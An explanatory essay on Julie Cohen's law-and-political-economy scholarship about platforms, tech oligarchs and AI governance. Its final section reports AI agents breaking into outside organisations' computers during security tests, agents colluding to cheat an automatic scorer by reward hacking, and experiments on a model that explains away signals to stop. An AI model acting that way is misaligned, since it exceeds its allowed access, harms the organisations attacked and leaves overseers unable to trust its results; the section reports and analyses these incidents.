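# Julie E. Cohen and the law and political economy movement in technology law

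## What is law and political economy, and what is Cohen's part in it?

Julie E. Cohen is a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University Law Center. She writes about surveillance, privacy, intellectual property and platforms. Platforms are digital services that connect users, advertisers and developers and set the terms of their dealings. Her main book, *Between Truth and Power* (2019), is about the legal foundations of informational capitalism, an economic system in which firms profit mainly by controlling data, software and other intangible resources.

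Much of this work belongs to, or at least borders on, law and political economy (LPE), a movement in American legal scholarship. LPE scholars study how law creates and distributes economic power and how to make that power democratic. They use "political economy" in its nineteenth-century sense, the relation between politics and the economy, and not to mean the use of economic models to explain how governments behave. Their main opponent is law and economics, an older school that judges legal rules mainly by their efficiency.

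### The argument against law and economics

The nearest thing LPE has to a manifesto is *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework*, which the law professors Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Singh Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and K. Sabeel Rahman published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020. They criticise what they call the "Twentieth-Century Synthesis", a division of labour among legal fields that took shape from the 1970s. In the fields that lawyers think of as being about the market, such as contract, property, antitrust and intellectual property, scholars made efficiency the main test of a good rule. In constitutional law and other public fields, scholars still asked when coercion is legitimate, but they looked mostly at how the state treats individuals and ignored economic power. This left lawyers with no obvious field in which to ask whether a private concentration of wealth was compatible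 with democracy.

Britton-Purdy and colleagues use a loaf of bread to show what is wrong with efficiency as a test. Efficiency in this literature usually means "wealth maximisation", the idea that goods should go to whoever is willing to pay most for them. Suppose a starving poor man has some bread and a rich man is slightly hungry. The rich man would pay more for it because he has more money. Taking the bread by force and giving it to the rich man therefore counts as a gain in wealth, even if he never pays and even though the poor man needed it far more.

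Nobody in law and economics recommends this, and the four authors concede that few scholars now defend wealth maximisation as a moral principle. They object to what analysts do in practice. Adding up costs and benefits requires a common unit, which is nearly always money, so the wishes of people with more money count for more.

Defenders of the efficiency test have a good answer in Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 1994 argument that lawmakers should design legal rules for efficiency alone and redistribute through taxes. They reasoned that a legal rule that shifts income from rich to poor discourages work just as a tax does, and also distorts the activity it governs. If they are right, the poor man does better under efficient property rules and a generous tax system than under property rules that favour him. Much then depends on whether the redistribution actually happens, which Britton-Purdy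 and colleagues doubt. They also cite other scholars' criticisms of the argument, though they think these did little to weaken its influence.

LPE's positive proposals draw on ideas older than the movement. Early in the twentieth century a group of American jurists, the Legal Realists, attacked the idea that markets are free of the state until it intervenes. Robert Hale argued in a 1923 essay that bargaining always rests on coercion supplied by law. An owner can hold out for a price, for example, because the state will keep everyone else away from the property. Law-and-economics scholars accepted the Realist point that law makes markets but, according to Britton-Purdy and colleagues, gave up the Realists' interest in unequal power within those markets. The four authors want to revive that interest. They propose that legal scholars analyse power where they now analyse efficiency, and that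 they treat the shape of the economy as a matter for democratic decision, with equality as the aim. They offer more a programme than a finished theory, and they warn that readers will find counterexamples to everything they assert.

### The institutions

In *Introduction*, their opening essay for the *Journal of Law and Political Economy*, the editors Harris and Varellas (2020) trace the movement's history to before its Yale branch began. A group of legal scholars called ClassCrits began holding workshops on law and class in 2007. In 2013 one of its founders and two colleagues formed the Association for the Promotion of Political Economy and Law. Students in a Yale seminar taught by Kapczynski organised the LPE Blog, which began publishing in 2017. In 2018 the four scholars who wrote the framework article launched the LPE Project to house the blog and other activities. The journal published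 its first issue in 2020.

Harris and Varellas also dispute a common account of LPE's origins, which describes it as Legal Realism revived for an age of renewed inequality. They trace the movement to feminist legal theory and critical race theory as well, and they see the inseparability of class power from racial and gender hierarchy as one of its central claims.

The movement later gained a membership body, the Association of Law and Political Economy. About 500 people attended its first conference, in Richmond, Virginia, in February 2026. The second is scheduled for June 2027 in Boston, according to the association's call for papers.

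### What Cohen contributed, and when

Cohen was working on these questions before the blog existed. In *The regulatory state in the information age*, Cohen (2016) argued that the shift from an industrial to an informational economy had left regulators with methods that no longer fit. She named three problems that regulators had failed to solve. "Platform power" is the ability to use technical protocols to link markets that look separate or to limit who can take part in a market. An app store operator's control over which payment systems apps may use would be a simple example. "Infoglut" is a flow of information too large for anyone to manage. "Systemic threat" is a probability of future harm.

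In the article, Cohen also warned about the remedies. Regulators had begun to work more informally and to rely on networks of technical experts to define the relevant standards. She found these arrangements hard for outsiders to inspect and very prone to capture, meaning control by the firms under regulation. She was already framing the whole subject as one of "evolving political economy" and using the term informational capitalism, so she did not get the framing or the term from the LPE Project.

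Cohen's first documented appearance among the LPE founders was on 6 April 2018, at a two-day workshop at Yale Law School. Kapczynski convened it with Jack Balkin and Yochai Benkler, two senior scholars of law and the internet. The agenda that Kapczynski printed in *Law and the Political Economy of Technology* lists Cohen in the opening session, "Defining the Political Economy Problem", with Benkler and Daniel Markovits. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, spoke the next day on platform power. The convenors had circulated a set of questions, including whether control over data and platforms was replacing intellectual property as the main legal support of economic power. Cohen had been writing about both subjects.

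A series of blog posts followed, which Kapczynski opened on 1 June 2018. The posts covered subjects ranging from worker surveillance to liability for internet-connected devices. Cohen's piece, *Technology, Political Economy, and the Role(s) of Law*, has the same title as her workshop paper. It appeared on the LPE Blog and on Balkinization, a legal blog, where it is dated 13 June. In it she argued that law helps to build a new economic order from the start and does not merely react to it. She had adapted the post from the first part of the manuscript of *Between Truth and Power*, a project that was already well advanced.

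Scholars in the movement quickly took up the book. Kapczynski reviewed it in the *Yale Law Journal*, and Harris and Varellas cite it as an example of LPE scholarship. The LPE Project now lists Cohen as a speaker on informational capitalism, intellectual property, and technology.

Cohen is better described as an early contributor whose book then influenced the movement's thinking about technology than as a founder. The framework article identifies its four authors as the cofounders of the LPE Project, and Harris and Varellas do not name her in their account of how the various bodies began. The Association of Law and Political Economy's *CFP Reminder* names nineteen people as the new association's organising group, and she is not among them.

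### Work alongside the movement

Cohen has done most of her later joint work through other institutions, but on similar themes. In 2023 the journal *Law and Contemporary Problems* devoted an issue to "regulatory managerialism". The Regulatory Review's *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* (2024), a report on one of the issue's articles, explains the term as the use of business management techniques in regulation. Cohen wrote the issue's introduction with the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman. She may well have done more, since Boyd (2023), one of the contributors, singles out Cohen and Waldman for thanks among the participants in the symposium that led to the issue.

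Cohen and Waldman's *Introduction* (2023) starts from a debate about what administrative lawyers in the late 1990s called the "new governance". Agencies were issuing guidance where they had once made binding rules, negotiating where they had once sued, and handing regulatory tasks to private firms. Admirers called this flexible, and critics called it an abdication of public responsibility. Cohen and Waldman think both camps missed that managerial regulation has its own techniques and logic, which go beyond a taste for informality and privatisation. They also see an affinity between managerial government and an economy in which firms produce and control things through information.

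They think it is unrealistic to undo the managerial changes and return to the earlier regulatory state, because lawmakers built its tools for the harms of an industrial society. Some readers of LPE might not expect this conclusion. It repeats the 2016 argument, with a fuller account of what had replaced the older tools.

The Redesigning the Governance Stack project at Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, where Cohen is a faculty co-director, aimed to design new tools to replace the inadequate old ones. Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* page calls for "a complete overhaul" of the institutions that govern technology companies. According to Georgetown Law's *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026), participants worked out details of implementation in papers on six topics, including regulatory monitoring, enforcement, and the technology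 that government itself buys and uses. Cohen co-wrote at least one of the papers, a study of how regulators make policy, with Nina-Simone Edwards, Meg Leta Jones and Paul Ohm, according to Georgetown Law's *Just Released* (2025).

She has also kept up a connection with Yale, but through its Information Society Project, a separate centre from the LPE Project. In *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, written for a special issue that the centre produced with the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Cohen (2023) argued that debates about online speech dwell too much on who owns and controls platforms. She wanted more attention to the underlying tracking and advertising systems, which in effect govern what people see.

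That interest in technical systems comes largely from outside LPE. In *Between Truth and Power*, Cohen draws on legal theory, communication studies, organisation studies and science and technology studies, a field that examines how social choices and technology shape each other. The influence of that last field is clear in a short essay on platforms, *Introduction*, in which Cohen (2018) rejected both the hope that technology will free people if law does not interfere and the fear that technology must destroy the rule of law. Both views assume that technology has a fixed direction. Cohen argued that information technologies are highly configurable, so parties with money and a stake in the outcome can steer their development. She similarly described legal institutions as arenas in which interested parties fight over what will count as normal business and what will count as harm. The 2020 framework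 article is mainly about legal thought, whereas Cohen's work requires readers to consider software design and legal doctrine together.

### Criticism of the school

Law-and-economics scholars have responded to LPE's challenge. *Law and Political Economy*, an article subtitled "Missing Markets, Missing Law, and Missing Political Economy", argues mainly that LPE has no coherent theoretical foundation and that its adherents do not engage with empirical evidence. It credits law and economics with consistent theory and decades of tested research. The critics want LPE to develop into a proper rival and suggest how it could.

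On theory, the critics have some support inside the movement. The closest thing to a reply came at the 2026 Richmond conference, where the organisers asked six leading figures whether LPE has a method. In *What Is LPE?*, Kapczynski, Blalock and colleagues gave conflicting answers. Rahman said yes, reasoning that all methods are just orientations. Angela Harris said no and saw no problem in that. Aslı Bâli described a shared orientation without a single method, in which scholars show that outcomes that seem natural are products of law and then trace how law allocates power. Benkler came closest to the critics, saying that LPE has no method but needs one, and that without shared methods it is unlikely to change the legal profession as law and economics did. In *Dispatches from the ALPE Convention Floor*, Bhandary-Alexander quotes a student who thought the panel was anxious about how deep the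 theoretical differences run.

A movement can do without a single method, but that does not answer the complaint about evidence, which is more serious for some claims than for others. The bread example is an argument about what the law ought to count as a gain, so no measurement of efficiency could refute it. The claim that efficiency-minded legal thought helped to cause today's inequality does need evidence about causes. Britton-Purdy and colleagues cite good evidence that inequality has risen and that American policy follows the preferences of the rich, but that evidence shows much less about how far legal scholarship contributed to this outcome.

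*The Law and Political Economy Project*, a second critical article, criticizes the same weakness. It argues that LPE scholars look back to 1945–1973 as a golden age that ended for no clear reason. The article attributes the end of that period to high inflation combined with high unemployment, declining competitiveness abroad, and the cost of the Cold War. It also argues that American prosperity after 1945 had owed most to the wartime ruin of other economies, so policymakers had reasons to change course that had little to do with ideology. The criticism is fair as a warning against nostalgia, although Britton-Purdy and colleagues acknowledge that economic conditions in the postwar decades were exceptional. It applies less to Cohen, because she and Waldman have ruled out a return to the older regulatory state, and the history in her 2018 post begins with the enclosure of common land in Britain,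 long before the postwar period.

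## How does law create the power of technology companies, on Cohen's account?

Cohen takes her history of enclosure from Karl Polanyi, the political economist who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi described how Britain changed from an agrarian economy into an industrial one. Landowners enclosed common land, people moved from farms to cities, and factory owners hired them for wages. People also came to think of labour, land and money as commodities, and trade that had been part of local community life moved into what they called "the market".

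Cohen stresses that law was "in on the ground floor" and that each of these steps needed legal support. Without enabling rules, nobody could have enclosed a common or run a factory on wage labour. Rules to protect people from the results came later, after the harm had mounted. She finds the same sequence in the United States, where changes in private and commercial law favoured industry during the nineteenth century, well before the constitutional battles over the regulatory state.

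### Three shifts

Cohen describes the rise of informational capitalism as three shifts that parallel Polanyi's. Kapczynski's *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a long review of *Between Truth and Power*, goes through the legal changes behind each shift.

American law turned intangible resources into property. It came to let corporations own patents and copyrights, and claim both what their employees created and later works that built on it. Trademark law, which had mainly protected buyers from confusion, came to treat a brand's reputation more like property. Looser rules on licensing trademarks also let McDonald's control the work of people in its franchises while denying that it employed them.

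The factors of production, including labour and land, became data. Services such as Uber and TaskRabbit break up workplaces and manage labour through software. Land changed in the same way, because investors now trade complex securities that depend on mortgages, without dealing in the houses themselves. That trade required nineteenth-century rules that let people own and sell debts, and looser rules, late in the twentieth century, on recording who holds a mortgage.

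Finally, exchange moved onto platforms. The Sears catalogue was a kind of platform because it brought buyers and sellers together, but the owner of a digital platform can also record every transaction, experiment on users and offer different people different terms. Amazon, for example, can watch what other sellers do on its marketplace and then compete with them. In the abstract of a 2017 article, which the P2P Foundation reposted as *Law for the Platform Economy*, Cohen even claimed that platforms replace markets rather than enter them.

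### Three questions for Facebook

Cohen's best illustration is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in April 2018. Members kept asking Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, what data the company collects, who owns it, and whether regulation is necessary.

Zuckerberg had narrowed the question of what data his company collects to what users deliberately post. Cohen's short answer is "Whatever it can." She says personal data is treated like the public domain in copyright law, a stock of material that anyone may take and build on. Users have no right to stop the company from taking their data, and the company can then call its processing methods its own innovation.

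Kapczynski describes some of the law behind this. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), New York's highest court held that gathering public information about someone did not count as intrusion, a privacy wrong. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors had turned a leukaemia patient's cells into a patented cell line without telling him. California's Supreme Court rejected his claim to own the cells, largely because it feared that such claims would discourage medical research. The Federal Trade Commission accepted data collection wherever a company could show notice and consent, no matter how long the privacy statement was.

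Facebook combines contract, trade secrecy and technical control to get much the same power over information that ownership would give it, though law students learn that nobody can own information as such. Its terms of use bind users, app developers and outside researchers. Its software determines what information they can reach, and trade secrecy protects what the company keeps internal. A contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it, but this matters little when everyone who wants access must agree first. Kapczynski adds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against hacking, made some breaches of such terms a crime. The Supreme Court has since read the statute more narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so it now gives these terms less support than when she wrote.

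Cohen answers the question of whether regulation is necessary with "Are you kidding me?" and then explains why Congress found it so hard to say the same. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Some people watching the congressional hearings hoped that Zuckerberg would admit Facebook was a media company, which would have undermined its claim to that shield. But the admission would also have strengthened Facebook's claim to another immunity, the First Amendment's protection of speech, which media companies can invoke.

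Companies have also portrayed their platforms as laboratories. On this view, when Facebook changes what people see, it is running experiments to learn what they find useful, and its own experts should fix any mistakes. Cohen thinks this image explains why legislators have asked Zuckerberg which regulations he would accept.

She calls these narratives "the law's first responses" to the demands of information capital, which is a loose use of the word "law". Courts must apply Section 230 because it is a statute, but Congress could ignore the laboratory metaphor. Such ideas can still become law when judges accept them, as in *Moore*, where the court's concern for innovation strongly influenced its decision about who could profit from the cells.

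### Zuboff's lawless territory

Kapczynski's review also covers Shoshana Zuboff's much more widely read *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argued that around 2002 Google discovered it could use data about its users to predict which advertisements they would click. Other companies followed and now aim to shape behaviour as well as predict it. Kapczynski admires Zuboff's account of these business models but thinks Cohen's is the better guide to private power.

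Kapczynski's main reason concerns law. Zuboff says surveillance companies thrive on "lawlessness". Kapczynski replies that a rule letting the first comer take data is a legal rule, just as a rule giving people property in their data would be. This matters in practice because reformers who understand which rules support a company's power know what they might change. But if the absence of a prohibition counts as law's contribution, then law contributes to everything, and the general claim can't be refuted. The claims about particular statutes and court decisions are more informative because they could turn out to be false.

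Kapczynski also finds Zuboff too concerned with individual autonomy. Zuboff says little about monopoly or Amazon's power over its workers, and she treats Apple as a model of a better capitalism. The evidence for mind control is also not very strong. In the leading study of psychologically targeted advertising, companies gained about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. An effect that small could still be profitable at Facebook's scale, and Kapczynski does not dismiss the danger, but she suspects that a significant reason companies want data is to charge each customer the most they will pay.

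Kapczynski also criticizes Cohen's book as "extremely dense" and says it neglects some of the law that its own argument needs. She thinks platforms could not have gained their present power if courts had refused to enforce agreements that people accept with a click. Trade secrecy also expanded. An influential legal summary of 1939 covered only information in continuous business use, while a model statute of 1979 extended protection to information about single events and even to failed research.

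The more serious gap in Cohen's account concerns what Kapczynski calls "encasement", the use of law to protect private power from later democratic change. Companies argue that forced disclosure of trade secrets or data is a taking of property, that selling data is protected speech, and that international trade agreements limit what national legislatures may do. Cohen's account seems to imply that lawmakers can change whatever law has created, but if companies win these arguments, an ordinary majority in Congress may not be enough to do so.

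Kapczynski points out that many legal supports of platform power came from people who wanted a freer internet, including herself and Cohen. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001, Cohen was a lead professor on a brief arguing that a ban on software for defeating copy protection violated the First Amendment. Technology companies later found such arguments very useful. Cohen's emphasis on powerful interests enlisting the law therefore needs some qualification, because critics of those interests also helped develop the legal arguments that benefited them.

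### Would the companies have become powerful anyway?

An economist could explain much of this power with little mention of law. A network becomes more valuable to each user as other people join, so the biggest tends to get bigger. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which also favours large companies. Product quality matters too. Google used data from earlier searches to improve later results.

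Cohen and Kapczynski both accept that network effects encourage monopoly. Kapczynski, following Yochai Benkler, argues that technology does not make monopoly inevitable, because law and social forces shape both technology and markets. This is surely right, but it does not show how much law contributed.

According to Cohen's review, Google handled 89% of internet searches in the United States and about 92% worldwide around 2018. This is a reason for some caution about her account, because countries with very different laws on privacy, speech and liability ended up with the same dominant search engine. American law may have helped Google to grow at home first. Anupam Chander, a legal scholar much warier than Cohen of regulating platforms, has argued that American legislation of the 1990s did a great deal to create Silicon Valley. But this better explains why the dominant search engine was American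 than why one company came to dominate.

Cohen's account is more convincing about what a dominant company may do with its position. The law lets Facebook forbid outside research in its terms of use, and Section 230 protects it from lawsuits. Network effects cannot explain these legal choices, and different rules would have left an equally large company with less power.

### From companies to their founders

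This account says little about the people who run the companies. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen argues that this omission matters because a few very rich men personally control most of the largest platforms. She starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's 2011 definition of oligarchs as people with massive material resources that they can use to defend or increase their own wealth and social position. Unlike capitalists, whose economic use of their resources has political effects, oligarchs use theirs politically, which has economic effects.

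Winters described four main kinds of oligarchy:

- Warlords use force directly and compete with one another.
- Ruling oligarchs govern together through institutions.
- Under a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler protects the wealth of the others, as Suharto did in Indonesia.
- Civil oligarchs leave force to the state, rely on the rule of law to protect their property, and concentrate on avoiding tax.

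Winters placed the United States close to civil oligarchy. Cohen thinks technology founders are a hybrid, because they hold board meetings and pay taxes "after a fashion" but govern their own platforms much as sultans would.

She also thinks Winters pays too much attention to defending wealth. In what she calls "wealth offense", the very rich multiply their wealth through hedge funds, startup investment and private equity, which together hold over $2 trillion by her count. These strategies work by exploiting regulated markets, so the people who use them have good reason to keep a functioning state.

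Control of infrastructure sets technology oligarchs apart. Their companies store data for government agencies, carry public debate and direct the flow of goods. They also collect detailed information about everyone who depends on these services. Cohen argues that the industrial tycoons of the late nineteenth century had no comparable combination of powers.

### Who has the votes

Cohen's argument centres on a legal device, the dual-class share. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes per share, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote per share. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, with a tenth of the equity. Family-controlled businesses such as publishers used the device first. Companies adopted it in the 1980s to resist hostile takeovers, and technology founders began using it around 2000.

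Ownership arrangements can change with a merger or a share sale. In 2025 Cohen described them as follows.

| Company | Founder's position |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) and Meta (Facebook) | Dual-class shares keep control with the founders |
| Palantir | A third class of shares secures 49.99% of the votes for three founders |
| SpaceX | Privately owned, with two tiers of shares that leave Elon Musk in effective control |
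| X | Musk bought a majority, then merged X into xAI, where his majority was larger |
| Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon | Founders kept majority ownership when the companies first sold shares to the public |
| Apple | An exception, because the founders had already diluted their stakes |
| OpenAI | An exception, with an independent board in control and its future structure uncertain |

The table supports a narrower claim than Cohen's. Founders who rely on ordinary shares lose votes as they sell. Bill Gates parted with most of his Microsoft stock long ago, and Jeff Bezos's stake in Amazon is now far below half. Cohen also counts Sundar Pichai among the "top-tier oligarchs", although he is Alphabet's hired chief executive and its founders have the controlling votes. Among the leading AI developers, her argument fits Google and xAI. OpenAI is one of her exceptions, and Anthropic is not on her list.

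It is also unclear how much founder control explains. Cohen believes it accounts for these companies' unusual defiance of regulators. Yet her examples include investigations that the European Commission opened in March 2024 into Alphabet, Apple and Meta for suspected breaches of its law on large platforms. If Apple was defying the Commission, it did so without a controlling founder. Founder control seems to better explain decisions that make little business sense, since shareholders who dislike them cannot remove the person responsible.

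### Remaking the state

Cohen's most ambitious claim is that technology oligarchs have moved from influencing government to rebuilding it. Her main example is the Musk-inspired Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which began work at the start of Donald Trump's second term in January 2025. Its staff dismissed federal employees, ended programmes and gained deep access to the computer systems that agencies use to authorise payments and process personal data.

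Cohen thinks the main purpose of DOGE was to put public institutions into a form that oligarchs could direct, though she also finds truth in the views of commentators who saw an attempt to shrink the government or saw Musk enriching himself. She points to the writer Curtis Yarvin, who has called for a "CEO" to run the government and for the mass retirement of its employees. The investor Peter Thiel has backed Yarvin. According to Cohen, Thiel and another investor, Marc Andreessen, helped recruit DOGE's staff, and Thiel's company Palantir was building a single database of the personal data the federal government holds.

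She sees a similar pattern in cryptocurrency. Its promoters promised money without a state, but ordinary buyers needed exchanges and digital wallets, which venture investors funded and controlled. Those investors also needed a link to the dollar, without which their profits would have had no clear value. She argues that in both cases oligarchs want a state that pays them and has less control over them.

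The evidence about DOGE's actions is much stronger than the evidence about its purpose. Cohen infers the purpose largely from people's writings and associations, and she calls her wider theory "speculative". Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, and Cohen describes the leading oligarchs as rivals who feud constantly. She is also unsure whether the country is moving towards collective rule by the rich or rule by one man. All this makes a shared plan less plausible, though rivals can still want some of the same changes.

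Jodi Short, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell in June 2025, explains why DOGE surprised scholars of regulation. They had long observed that businesses complain about rules but also want them, because rules create markets and limit competition. Decades of deregulatory politics had produced more rules. The usual theory of capture therefore assumes that an industry will keep its regulator and try to influence it. Short credits Cohen with beginning to explain why some businessmen might now prefer to dismantle it, but leaves open whether administrative law can restrain them.

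### Why antitrust does not reach the founder

Cohen said at an online event reported by Harvard Kennedy School that "antitrust is not personal." An antitrust case targets a company, not the founder's private fortune or the share structure that gives him control. If a court separated Instagram from Meta and gave every shareholder matching shares in both, Zuckerberg would control two companies. A forced sale to an outside buyer would end his control of Instagram, so antitrust can reduce personal power indirectly, but the proceeds would go to a company he still controlled. Cohen suggests that people eager to see the government break up Google should reconsider, since the main beneficiaries might be rival oligarchs with closer ties to the administration.

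Ignacio Cofone, reviewing the article for Jotwell in January 2026, extends the point to privacy law. Under rules based on consent, each person decides about his or her own data, but platforms exercise power over whole populations who cannot reasonably leave. Cofone and Short are both enthusiastic, which is expected because Jotwell, subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", publishes reviews of work that its reviewers admire. Neither tests whether founder control causes the behaviour that Cohen describes.

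Cohen concludes that the tools designed to limit corporate power are unlikely to work against oligarchs and that lawmakers will have to invent or rediscover others. She may be too pessimistic about ordinary corporate law. Dual-class shares exist because legislatures and stock exchanges permit them, and either could require the extra votes they give some shareholders to expire after some years.

Regulators can also bind executives personally, although they rarely do. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission imposed data-security duties on the alcohol-delivery company Drizly and its chief executive. A 2019 order had required Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's privacy compliance every quarter. One commissioner objected that the order did not reduce his power, and in 2023 the commission accused the company of repeatedly violating it.

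## How does Cohen's view of AI governance differ from safety-focused and innovation-focused views?

Most AI governance in the United States and Europe deals with models and their uses. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Cohen argues that regulators should pay much more attention to the data from which models learn. As in her earlier account of platforms, she focuses on the structural arrangements behind the technology, which puts her at odds with both safety and innovation advocates.

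### From web data to faulty output

Cohen begins with research on infrastructure such as roads and electrical grids. People stop noticing infrastructure once they depend on it, and notice it again when it breaks down. She thinks some very large datasets now work the same way. She calls them "datastructures", a word that covers both the data and the systems that collect and organise it. The word has a different meaning in computer science.

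Platforms build datastructures partly through software kits that they supply to the makers of websites and apps. The kits provide functions such as maps and logins, and send data about users back to the platform. Controlling the resulting dataset can give a company more power than controlling a physical network. The owner of a road can only let traffic through or stop it, but a company with the main mapping data can redirect drivers everywhere and steer them towards some destinations and away from others.

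Generative AI models learn largely from the public internet, including social media posts, videos and discussion threads. Users write much of this free material, advertisers pay for a good deal of it, and AI systems produce a growing share. Cohen thinks it also matters how platforms shape this material. Platforms measure what holds people's attention and show them more of it, which encourages people to produce more of it. A model trained on the result will learn the styles that platforms rewarded.

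She traces two faults to this source, which she calls "simulation" and "sociopathy." Simulation is a model's presentation of invented information as fact, and sociopathy is amoral or antisocial output. The usual terms are "hallucination" and "misalignment," but she thinks "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model can see and understand, and that "misalignment" makes a social problem sound technical. Her term "sociopathy" is open to the same objection as "hallucination," since it compares a model to a disordered person.

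One of Cohen's examples is an AI-generated scene of SpongeBob SquarePants flying a plane into the twin towers. She finds this unsurprising from systems trained on prank videos and violent games. She explains impressive output the same way. When ChatGPT produced a role-playing game about Supreme Court cases, a colleague thought it had made a great leap forward. Cohen replied, in effect, that the internet is full of games and of commentary on the Supreme Court.

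Such examples make the mechanism plausible but do little to test it, because almost any output will resemble something on the internet. The mechanism also explains sociopathy better than it explains simulation. A model that predicts likely text can invent a citation even if everything in its training data is true, since a false citation has the same form as a real one. Cohen accepts that some risk of invention will always remain. She expects the risk to be far greater in models that learn from systems built to spread conspiracy theories, but she offers no measurement of the difference.

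### Four approaches that leave the data alone

Cohen then criticises alignment, risk assessment, open source and acceleration. She doesn't group them, but here the first two represent a safety-focused view, which prioritises preventing harm from models, and the other two represent an innovation-focused view, which prioritises developing and spreading models.

Cohen uses "alignment" mainly to mean adjusting a model after its initial training. She compares it to content moderation, in which platforms use people and software to remove harmful posts while their ranking systems keep encouraging similar ones. She thinks AI developers likewise put enormous effort into "training the garbage out of the model" without asking how it got in.

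China is an awkward case for Cohen because its government does pay attention to training data, encouraging developers to use datasets that reflect "core socialist values". She concludes that democratic governments must separate the quality of data from control over content. On this view, a regulator could limit how heavily engagement counts in a dataset without deciding which opinions a model may learn. The distinction is appealing but would be hard to maintain, because Cohen's own examples of bad inputs include nativist screeds and hate propaganda, and a regulator would have to judge content to reduce them.

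Cohen concedes that some enthusiasm for alignment is "undoubtedly genuine", and that training and fine-tuning would have important roles in any working system of AI accountability. But she objects to making them the centre of such a system.

Cohen found no commonly agreed standards for risk assessment, and she calls developing them "a very good idea". But she objects that testing a model's outputs is an indirect way of finding out what is wrong with its inputs. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses by risk, imposes extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models and requires some documentation of training data, but she thinks this still gives regulators too little information about the data. She also has broader doubts about risk assessment, because companies have reason to play down long-term risks and methods that rely heavily on the past are poor at anticipating events such as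 financial crashes.

Advocates of open-source AI want developers to publish their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model responds, so that outsiders can find and correct faults. Cohen's main example of such an advocate is Meta. She replies that Meta and other leading developers keep their datasets secret, so outsiders could inspect only part of the system. She compares this to media players for open-source computers, which must still contain secret components to play copyrighted films lawfully.

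Accelerationists hold that more data, computing power and energy will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then exceeds human abilities, and that more capable systems will correct present faults. Cohen disputes both claims. Developers expect to run short of human writing and plan to generate synthetic data, which would probably repeat the old patterns. Some researchers have found that models become incoherent when trained repeatedly on AI output, although she acknowledges that others dispute how far this applies. She also thinks that more powerful models with more of the same data are "virtually certain" to make the present faults worse.

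### The race to artificial general intelligence

In the last part of *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen adds a political objection. She groups the pursuit of AGI with private cities and space colonies, as projects technology founders hope will let them leave or rebuild existing institutions. If AI takes over important decisions and the production of knowledge, employees, academics, regulators and judges will have fewer chances to object. She sees the race to build AGI as an attempt to displace "messy humans and their inconvenient moral and ethical commitments".

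Cohen's evidence that technology leaders are hostile to democracy is uneven. Marc Andreessen has described decaying institutions as the enemy. But she also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting society and technology to evolve together while AI systems meet safety requirements, which is hard to read as hostility.

Cohen attributes much of the enthusiasm for AGI to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh very heavily in present decisions. On this view, if AGI will bring vast benefits to future people, its present harms look small. Regulating emissions may also seem unnecessary, because AGI will solve climate change. Cohen asks who is harmed in the meantime, and points to mining, energy use and the badly paid work of cleaning and labelling data.

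Cohen treats "doomerism", the fear that AI may kill everyone, as a competing school within longtermist thought. She says entrepreneurs who share this fear still build AI while trying to speed up safety research. This description fits Anthropic quite well, since it does a great deal of alignment research and says it supports a coordinated approach to pacing AI development. Cohen cites an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the company, as an example of accelerationist thinking.

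But the fear does not depend on longtermism. People who give no special weight to future generations would still have good reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone now alive.

Cohen says that whether these projects will succeed technically is not her main concern. She can fairly set that question aside when discussing effects that do not depend on success, such as researchers moving from universities to companies, but it matters more when she describes the future. She fears that a few owners will use AI to control everyone else, whereas many safety researchers fear that nobody will control it. If those researchers are right, she is wrong about who would end up with the power, but alignment could also give the owners the obedient systems she worries about if it works. Neither she nor a safety advocate can settle this without asking what the technology will be able to do.

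### Web data or later training?

Recent incidents have made the safety researchers' fear less hypothetical. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had done this, and Anthropic reported the same of its own agents in September 2026. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

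Cohen defines sociopathy by the content that models produce, and most of her examples are texts and images. Safety advocates can reply that someone must test what agents do and train them to stop harmful behaviour, whatever its cause. Given her concessions, she could accept this. Whether bad web data is the root cause of such behaviour, as her theory would suggest, is a harder question.

The incidents seem to point to later training. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, giving it tasks and rewarding high scores. The model may then learn "reward hacking", which means getting the score without doing the task properly. Many of the OpenAI agents in METR's investigation had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scorer.

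Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this explanation. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

The researchers also compared models on "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. They took a copy of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, from midway through reinforcement learning and gave it more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Both versions had learned from the same web data, so that data cannot explain the difference, though it could explain some of the bias they shared.

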